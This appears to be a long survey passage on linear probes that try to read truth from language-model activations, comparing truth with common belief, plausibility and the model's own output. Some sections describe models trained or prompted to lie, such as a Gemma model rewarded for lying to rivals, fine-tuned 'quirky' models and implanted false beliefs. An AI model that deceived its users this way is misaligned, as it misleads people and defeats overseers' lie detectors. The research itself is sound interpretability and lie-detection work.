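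Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in LLaMA3-8B, both base and tuned, and in tuned versions of LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. A classifier built on these directions labelled simple statements with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which a tuned model lies after being given a reason to, such as having to sell something, and reported 93.8% accuracy. A summary of *Truth is Universal* describes an earlier version of the comparison, in which the classifier correctly detected 95% of these cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for the method of Burns and colleagues.

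The summary's author acknowledges, in reply to a reader, that *G* might not be a single feature that the model uses. It could be a combination of several features that happens to work on every kind of statement tried so far.

### Truth directions change from layer to layer

The lengths of the two directions change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

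Each probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

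The lengths of *G* and *P* fit this pattern. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *G* for about 10%, so the probe should reverse. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, *G* accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in a presumably untuned model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

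This makes the negation failure a weaker objection to truth directions in general. A probe at layer 7 may fail only because the model has not yet combined the fact with the word "not". But near-perfect accuracy on one kind of statement is poor evidence that a probe has found truth, since the probes at layer 7 were that accurate and still failed on negated statements.

### Statements that take several steps to check

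Probes have more persistent trouble with statements that the model cannot check by recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and equations with one, two or three operations. True and false equations became separable only in later layers, and never cleanly when they had two or three operations.

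At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities worked well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but not on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe trained on arithmetic problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three. Yet a probe trained on single arithmetic operations scored 0.96 on simple facts about cities, so transfer between very different subjects can work better than transfer from easy to harder problems in the same subject.

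Poulis and colleagues did not check how often the models could answer these questions. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may be unable to work out the result by the time it reaches the full stop. Its activations would then contain no information about whether the statement is true, and the probe would fail because of the model's arithmetic, not because of how it represents truth. This explanation fits the lists of five cities less well. The score of 0.82 shows that the activations do contain information about whether those statements are true, but in a different direction from the one that works for shorter lists. Harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

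The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. For probes trained on one operation, transfer rose from 0.96 to 1.0. For probes trained on two, it had been weak and rose to 0.96. Base models may respond differently, since developers train tuned models to answer such questions.

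### One direction or many?

If truth directions differ between tasks, a model might have a separate one for each kind of claim. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued for a view of this kind in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Their probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, which is somewhat different from judging whether a statement it has read is true.

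In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one kind of statement scored above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and also worked well on the other four.

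The same probes scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. The score on this second set fits neither a probe that responds to literal truth regardless of context, which should have scored close to 0, nor one that responds to honesty, which should have scored close to 1.

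A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the two kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find it. But as they acknowledge, the direction could work on every dataset without being a single feature. If truth about cities lay along one direction and truth about arithmetic along another, at right angles to the first, a probe that added the two would classify both kinds of statement correctly.

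Their other experiments support the idea of a range. They repeatedly found a direction that worked for all the datasets, removed it from the activations, and looked for another. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing several general directions, they could still find ones that worked on a single kind of statement and were near chance on the rest. When they removed information about one kind of truth, the retrained probes carried over to some other kinds but not all.

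Ying and colleagues also question how researchers compare directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two probes, which weights every dimension equally. But the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences in the rest hardly affect how a probe classifies statements. When they weighted dimensions by how much the activations varied, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So two probes can be almost at right angles by the usual measure and still classify statements similarly.

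General directions did little to change a model's answers. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues moved the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction and compared the log probability of the right answer with that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement improved the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07. These effects are far smaller than those Marks and Tegmark found, but the tasks were very different, since this model had to answer a question rather than label a statement.

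Tuning causes some of the separation between kinds of truth. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on lies told to please the user. In the tuned versions, they scored 0.59 and 0.62. Researchers who study only tuned models may therefore underestimate how much the kinds of truth have in common after pretraining.

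### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All these probes sort statements into true and false, with no category for claims the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category. They wrote statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 base and tuned models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

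The researchers adapted several two-way probes, including the difference of means and the method of Bürger and colleagues, to label a statement "neither" when the evidence did not clearly favour true or false. These probes often labelled the statements about invented things true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly between subjects. The researchers' own method did better. It learns which tokens in a sentence carry the relevant signal, instead of always using the last one, and trains separate classifiers for true, false and neither.

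The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-way probes, because they weren't trained on any statements of the third kind. Some of the facts were also obscure, such as which experimental drug treats tumours, and a small model may not have learned them. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by using facts that their models had almost certainly learned. But unlearned facts can't explain the whole result, because the three-way method did better with the same models and statements.

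Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and concluded that models do not represent truth and falsehood along a single line. Part of this result may come from how they defined the directions. Each classifier separates one of three categories (true, false and unknown) from the other two. Suppose the average true statement lies at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average unknown one at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, but the direction from the other two categories to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the one for "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between these directions is −0.8. It would be −1 if unknown statements lay halfway between true and false ones. The finding is therefore good evidence that unknown statements do not lie at that midpoint, but weaker evidence about how true and false relate to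 each other.

### How far the separation reaches

The best-supported result concerns short statements of familiar facts. *How High Is 0.6?* found that on most of its datasets of such statements, a classifier that saw only the wording did little better than chance, so the probes' high scores must come from something the model adds to the words. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports high scores even in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A single axis found without training a classifier scored 0.938 on new pairs of statements, and a full linear probe scored 0.989. With randomly shuffled labels, the single axis averaged 0.588.

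In the LLaMA-2 family, transfer to new subjects was reliable only in models with at least 13 billion parameters, and it was better when the training data included both statements and their opposites. Within those limits, the result holds for base models, so the separation between true and false statements cannot come from tuning. Ravfogel and colleagues offer one account of how prediction alone could produce it.

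The evidence on claims that take several steps to check comes from tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters. In these models, probes trained on simple facts fell to around chance accuracy when checking a statement required counting through a list of three or more cities. Nobody has shown whether larger models or base models have the same limit.

Almost all the statements used in the strongest results are also uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes might therefore respond to what people commonly believe rather than to what is true.

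## Do truth probes detect truth, or what is believed or plausible?

Researchers train probes on statements labeled true or false, and they usually choose ones whose labels nobody disputes. The true statements are then widely believed and the false ones are not, so a probe that detected common belief would score as well as one that detected truth. Telling the two apart requires statements that are false but widely believed, or true but not widely believed. Most studies of probes have not used such statements, though several have ruled out other explanations for the probes' accuracy.

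### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) analyses this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A researcher might train a probe on conversations with allies to read the bit from the model's activations. But in those conversations, the bit is always the same as the answer the task calls for. A probe trained to detect that answer would learn from the same examples with the same labels, so it would be the same probe.

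In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained on its conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the bit in conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the bit, so the activations still contained it.

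In a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals, two probes were right about every new conversation with an ally, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A probe's perfect score with allies therefore did not predict its score with rivals. The game is artificial because the prompt states the bit, so the model only has to retain it. But the argument about labels applies to any two properties that coincide in the training data, including truth and common belief.

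### A two-by-two test

A test that separates truth from common belief needs four kinds of statement. The table gives an example of each and shows whether four possible detectors would score it high or low.

| Statement | Truth | Common belief | True and believed | True or believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, believed: "Paris is in France" | High | High | High | High |
| True, not believed: "Genesis does not name the fruit that Eve ate" | High | Low | Low | High |
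| False, believed: "According to Genesis, Eve ate an apple" | Low | High | Low | High |
| False, not believed: "Paris is in Japan" | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The usual training sets contain only the kinds of statements in the top and bottom rows, where all four detectors agree. The detectors give different results on the statements in the two middle rows.

A probe might also respond partly to truth and partly to belief. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be 1 for a widely believed statement and −1 for one that is not. Suppose that the average score is

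score = *a t* + *b c*

Ordinary truths then score *a* + *b* and ordinary falsehoods −(*a* + *b*), so we can learn only the sum from them. Surprising truths score *a* − *b*. If ordinary truths average 2.0 and surprising ones 1.2, then *a* is 1.6 and *b* is 0.4, and the probe responds mainly to truth.

A model's own mistakes can make a truth probe look like a probe for popular belief. If a model has wrongly learned from its training text that Genesis mentions an apple, a probe that perfectly read the model's judgment would call the claim true. The test should therefore use statements that the model can judge correctly in at least some contexts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies such a filter to role-playing models. The researchers sample five answers to each question from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and discard the questions it answers incorrectly. They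 call the position it consistently takes its "default belief". A base model has no such role, so researchers would have to choose a neutral context for it, such as an encyclopedia article.

No study appears to have run the full two-by-two test on a base model's activations. The surprising truths and misconceptions that Wen and colleagues collected could supply the middle two rows, but their study measured base models' answers without using probes. Those statements also separate truth from plausibility rather than from belief, so researchers would still need to survey what people believe.

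### Rival properties and imperfect labels

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave experimental and conceptual reasons to doubt that probes had found truth. They reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains small neural networks on statements about several subjects and tests them on a different subject. They used LLaMA 30b, a base model with 33 billion parameters.

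The probes did fairly well on scientific facts, but poorly when the researchers added "not" to the same sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on more data, including the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These improved on the negated facts but were still not much better than guessing:

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
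|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

They concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Poulis and colleagues found that linear probes in a tuned Llama model failed on statements containing "not" mainly in early layers, which are too early to explain the original probes' failures near the end of the network. But linear probes later did much better on cleaner statements, so the failures may be due to the original probes or their training data.

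The conceptual objection would stand even if the probes had worked on every negation. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could track and still score well on the same data, including "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers cannot easily rule these out, because the statements they can confidently label as true or false tend to be ones on which people agree. Disputed statements would separate truth from belief, but researchers might label them incorrectly.

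Wrong labels can favour a probe for common belief. One of the datasets labels "Humans have five senses" as true, although Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this is not clearly so. A probe that had found popular belief would match this label, but one that had found the truth might not. Marks and Tegmark warn that one of their test sets also contains statements that are ambiguous or have an unclear truth value. One statement labelled "true" says that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, which is right in botany but not in cooking.

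Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether an accurate probe reveals what the model believes. They compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Similarly, a probe could derive correct answers from information in the activations even if the model never uses those answers.

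### Why consistency does not single out truth

Contrast-consistent search trains probes without labels. Burns and colleagues justified it by arguing that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained these probes on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers in their main results, the probes had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, the probes gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with it 0.035. This happened even though the researchers had subtracted the average activation of each group to prevent it.

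Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The property could be whether a question mentions a bird. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "No" version *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The loss for each question is then

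[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, so a probe for birds does as well as one for truth. A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Any such probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value on each question where its answer differs from the chosen one. The loss stays the same, provided that it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

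Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not show which probe will result from training, or whether a linear probe could express each of these properties. They therefore looked for cases in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Probes that had distinguished positive from negative reviews fell to 50% accuracy, and many instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert with whom "everyone agrees", then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

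Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this probe might have detected only whether two words matched, rather than consensus, because each prompt contained Alice's verdict and then a second verdict. In another experiment, Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because of a dislike of capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, though they did well on other subjects. Two other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so these results are not evidence against them.

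The same study comes closest to probing a base model on misconceptions, because it also tried the unsupervised methods on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt, but improved when the prompt told the model to take the questions literally and avoid common myths. Even high accuracy would not have shown that the probes had found truth. The researchers use the labels to decide which end of a direction means "true", and on a set that contains only misconceptions and their corrections, common belief is the opposite of truth. They would therefore reverse a probe that perfectly tracked common belief and score it as a perfect truth probe.

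Checking more rules of logic would exclude some rivals to truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. For instance, popular belief can break the rule for "and". If 60 of 100 people believe one claim, 60 believe another, and only 20 believe both, then most people accept each claim but most reject the two together, which is inconsistent. However, these checks would not exclude the beliefs of a consistent expert or school of thought. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many features that track such beliefs, since predicting internet text requires some grasp of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

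### Separating true text from likely text

A probe could also respond to how probable the text is. A model assigns a high probability to the ending of "The city of Paris is in ..." if it makes the statement true, and a low probability if it makes it false. Across Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth was correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement at 0.85. The correlation was 0.95 for the Spanish translations.

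Adding "not" reverses the relation between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, though "France" makes the statement false. The correlation between probability and truth was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that detects probable text should therefore misclassify most negated statements.

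To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect probability, using passages LLaMA-13B wrote that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on ordinary translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements together with their opposites did much better on negations. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

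This result also counts against a simple version of the frequency hypothesis, in which a probe measures how often a statement appears, because hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Japan. But it does not rule out that the probe measures assertion share. Nearly all passages that mention where Paris is put it in France, so a model that combined them would reject Japan even if no source did so explicitly.

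The result also does not separate truth from belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Negation changes which words are likely, but truth and belief still agree. It is true that Paris is not in Japan, and people believe it.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

A probe may instead detect the answer the model is about to give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated that answer from the correct one by fine-tuning base models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In one of the 12 tasks, Bob's sums were correct except that the first digit was one too high.

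The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output agreed, and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe for the output should have followed Bob's mistakes. Instead, probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer. The study measures their success as

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones with Bob, it scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output.

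So a model can retain the correct answer while writing a different one, at least after this training. Advocates of truth directions would hope to find the same thing in a model that repeats a common misconception. But Bob's errors came from a small amount of later training and appeared only with one name, whereas a real misconception comes from many sources in the pretraining text. The correct answers to most of the tasks were also the ones ordinary text would support.

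One task did resemble a real misconception. Bob mistook the largest city in a region for its capital, much as people mistake New York City for the capital of New York State. The models had trouble learning this mistake, and the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, too close to show what the probes had detected.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, which could suggest that the model represents the truth while its output follows popular text. Liu and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both base models. For GPT-J, the accuracy of the two methods was:

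| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Crowdworkers' true and false statements | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the model represented the truth but wrote something else, the probe should often be confidently right where the model's answer is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on the crowdworkers' statements, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, or each did better on a different part of the data. This is why averaging the two improved accuracy on the science questions by almost 2 points over the probe alone.

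The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correctly answered questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. A gap between probe and output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truths it doesn't state. But none of these datasets was made up of misconceptions, where a model that represents the truth but imitates popular text would be most likely to state something it represents as false.

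### Playing historical figures

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closest to the two-by-two test, though it tests past beliefs and uses tuned models. Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B-Instruct played 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides. The four main kinds of statement were true and believed at the time, true but not believed, false but believed, and false and not believed. For Darwin in 1882, the false but believed statements include the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. An AI model wrote 120 statements of each kind for every character.

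The researchers trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied them to these new ones. In the ordinary Llama model, true statements that people accepted at the time had an average score of 0.41. False statements averaged −1.10 if people believed them at the time and −0.97 if people rejected them. Whether people believed a false statement made little difference to its score, and the believed ones even scored slightly lower.

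Sturgeon and colleagues then trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods that the period believed from those it rejected. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the activations contain information that separates the two groups. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. But Ying and colleagues showed that the ordinary cosine can miss similarities between probes, so the average scores are better evidence that the truth probe was not detecting what the period believed. The new probe may also have learned to recognise old scientific theories, since the rejected falsehoods included invented historical events.

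The evidence is weaker for the fourth group, truths that people of the period would have rejected. These scored 0.24 below truths that people of the period accepted, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had not matched the two groups by subject, and they took the measurement at layer 30 of Llama. In a check on Marks and Tegmark's statements in a chat format, the probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, but its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56.

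To measure the effect of role-play, the study compares how the scores of the two groups of falsehoods change:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 when the model was prompted to play the character, and 0.93 when it had also been briefly trained on the character's answers. Giving the model 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without a name, produced a gap of 0.46. In general, role-play lowered the scores of both groups, but the scores of the believed falsehoods fell less.

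These gaps do not mean that the model came to represent Darwin's errors as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after brief training, only 0.05 higher than before, while truths from the period scored 0.86. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended the believed falsehoods only 14% of the time.

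Some of the gap may not depend on the character. According to the main text, neutral facts did not reproduce the effect, but an appendix shows that they produced smaller positive gaps in Llama. Biographical facts about the right character produced a gap of 0.88, facts about other characters 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts 0.33 to 0.36. In Qwen, only the right character's biography produced a positive gap.

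More thorough character training had a larger effect. In Llama, it raised the probe's scores for the believed falsehoods by 0.124 on the scale from false to true, and the model defended those falsehoods 62% of the time. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, raised the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. So training can change a probe's score for a statement without any change in whether the statement is true.

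Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, a concern they attribute partly to earlier work by Schouten and colleagues. They also note that old errors are plausible-sounding falsehoods, unlike the simple statements the probes were trained on.

A larger limit is that modern text rejects the aether too, so the low scores are equally compatible with a probe for truth and a probe for today's consensus. They do show that the probe did not treat a claim as true because people once believed it. A base model trained only on text from before 1913 would allow a stronger test, because the old errors were the consensus in that text. If a probe trained on uncontroversial statements gave high scores to the errors of that period, it would be detecting consensus. Low scores would favour the view that it detects truth, in cases where the old text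 also contained evidence against the error.

### When the model's verdict changes

Researchers can also change what a model has learned and see whether the probe's output changes too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false facts and then applied truth probes. The probes largely classified the implanted falsehoods as true on multiple-choice questions, and did so more moderately on chat transcripts. Probe scores for the original model, before this training, also leaned towards the false facts in this comparison, so the researchers suspect the probes worked less well on those formats. If the effect is real, truth probes detect what a model has learned, whether or not it is true.

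A probe's reading can change during a conversation without any training. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged to the same questions after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. The paper also describes earlier work in which one model's assertion shifted another model's representation of whether a claim was true. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models hold a record of facts that context cannot alter, but neither shows that the probe detects popular opinion.

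Models can represent someone else's mistaken belief alongside the real situation. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained separate probes for the beliefs of a story's protagonist and an all-knowing "oracle". In Mistral-7B, probes on some attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, predicted these beliefs with over 75% accuracy, whether the protagonist was right or wrong. The design separates truth from belief, but only for one character in a story. A similar experiment could replace the protagonist's belief with what most people think.

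### Four criteria for belief

If a probe reads the model's own verdict, researchers need some way to decide whether that verdict deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- Accuracy: the representation is generally right about matters on which the model could be expected to know the answer.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output.
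- Coherence: the representation follows the rules of logic and probability, for example by not treating a claim and its negation as both true.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model works, as in the story of the uncle. The theorems about contrast-consistent search show that coherence alone is not enough either. The more uniform a representation is, the more reason we have to trust a probe on subjects that were not in its training data. Without uniformity, a model might still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation would contain them all.

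*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against these criteria using linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and moving their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which meets the criteria of accuracy and use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their findings support ascribing beliefs to models under some standard philosophical accounts.

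A model can meet these criteria and still represent as true whatever most of its sources say. A representation of popular opinion would be accurate about ordinary facts, useful for predicting text and similar across subjects. A coherence test might reveal it, because majority opinion can be inconsistent, but a model that tracks truth imperfectly could also get a moderate score. Testing accuracy separately on surprising truths and common misconceptions would be more informative, provided the model has had enough evidence to tell them apart.

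## Why would predicting text produce a truth signal?

Probes find a separation between true and false statements in the activations of large base models, although pretraining does not directly reward a model for making one. If training on text produces this separation, it must help the model predict text. Knowing the facts could help because people often write what is true. Knowing what kind of author is writing could also help, because some authors are right more often than others.

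### Truth as a means to prediction

Some critics think the training task rules out any sensitivity to truth. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which joins words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

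Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, being able to tell truth from falsehood could help a model predict the next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* draws a parallel with evolution, which favours organisms that pass on their genes, whether or not their beliefs are true. Humans still evolved to track the truth, at least in some domains.

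The reply shows only that a predictor could track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite evolutionary models in which an organism does better if it misjudges what it stands to gain from dealing with others, and models in which it does better not to learn from its surroundings at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from the training task, along with the separate objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

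### Facts, or only beliefs about them?

Even if prediction requires a model of something beyond words, that something could be the beliefs of the people who write. A fact usually reaches the page by way of a writer's mind, so a model that already knew what the writer believed would gain nothing from the fact:

P(text | belief, fact) = P(text | belief)

If a model represents a writer's belief that the fruit in Eden was an apple, also representing the fact that Genesis does not name the fruit will not improve its prediction of that writer's next sentence.

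A model seldom has information about what a writer believes, so the facts can still help it predict what the writer will say. If 95% of the people who write about a subject are right, the truth is a good guess at what the next one will write. But the truth helps only to the extent that writers agree with it. Where most of them are wrong, the model predicts better by learning their error.

This objection doesn't apply to some text, because the facts shape it directly rather than through someone's opinion. Measurements are the clearest case. A doctor who wrongly blames beriberi on a fungus may still record that patients recovered when their diet changed, because that is what the doctor observed. Reports of outcomes work the same way. A report of an election result depends on the votes, whatever a columnist forecast the day before.

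In an example from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), a tuned version of GPT-3 described a person's belief separately from the outcome. In the prompt, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber for the first time. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, but that Pat is wrong and both fall at the same rate.

Knowing the facts also helps a model predict calculations, since the last line of a long multiplication follows from the rules of arithmetic unless the writer makes a mistake, and mistakes are hard to predict. It helps less directly with corrections. A page that opens with "Many people think that Eve ate an apple" will probably go on to deny it, so a model has to learn which popular claims people correct. But a correction states what its writer believes. If Yadin-Israel is right, a writer who denies that the fruit was an apple and then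 traces the belief to the Latin pun on *malum* is passing on a new error.

To predict the doctor's report well, a model needs to represent both the fungus theory and the effect of diet, and to track which one each sentence depends on. The loss can therefore reward a model for representing the facts even if it never rewards preferring them to popular errors. The size of that reward depends on how much of the corpus consists of measurements, outcomes and calculations, which Levinstein and Herrmann do not estimate.

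### Inferring who is writing

Andreas accepts that text reflects its authors' beliefs and builds an account of language models on that idea. On this account, the model treats the author as a hidden variable, something it never observes but can estimate from what it does observe, much as one can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses. Its prediction is then an average over the possible kinds of author:

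P(next | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(next | author, context)

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model needs to predict what else a person with this belief would say, even though the belief is presumably false and rare in the training data.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions by a single author, who was not identified. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A probe on the network's activations halfway through an article identified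 the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average activation for A articles, 89% of what it wrote came from A.

The network as a whole believed neither A nor B. Andreas likewise concludes that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree, there is no reason to expect it to have its own belief about any given proposition, only those of the authors it imitates.

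Some evidence from real base models supports the account. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 models about 90 to 100 questions and answers about a historical figure's life, none of which identified the person, and then asked for the speaker's name. Given the facts about Hitler, the 32-billion-parameter model named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on other questions that depended on the speaker's identity, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. So a base model can identify the speaker and still fail to use that identity when answering other questions.

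Andreas also cites the "helpful" prompt, which attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and made GPT-3 more truthful on TruthfulQA. But the prompt mainly made the answers more noncommittal, so GPT-3 may have imitated the professor's caution more than the professor's knowledge.

### Truthful authors as a group

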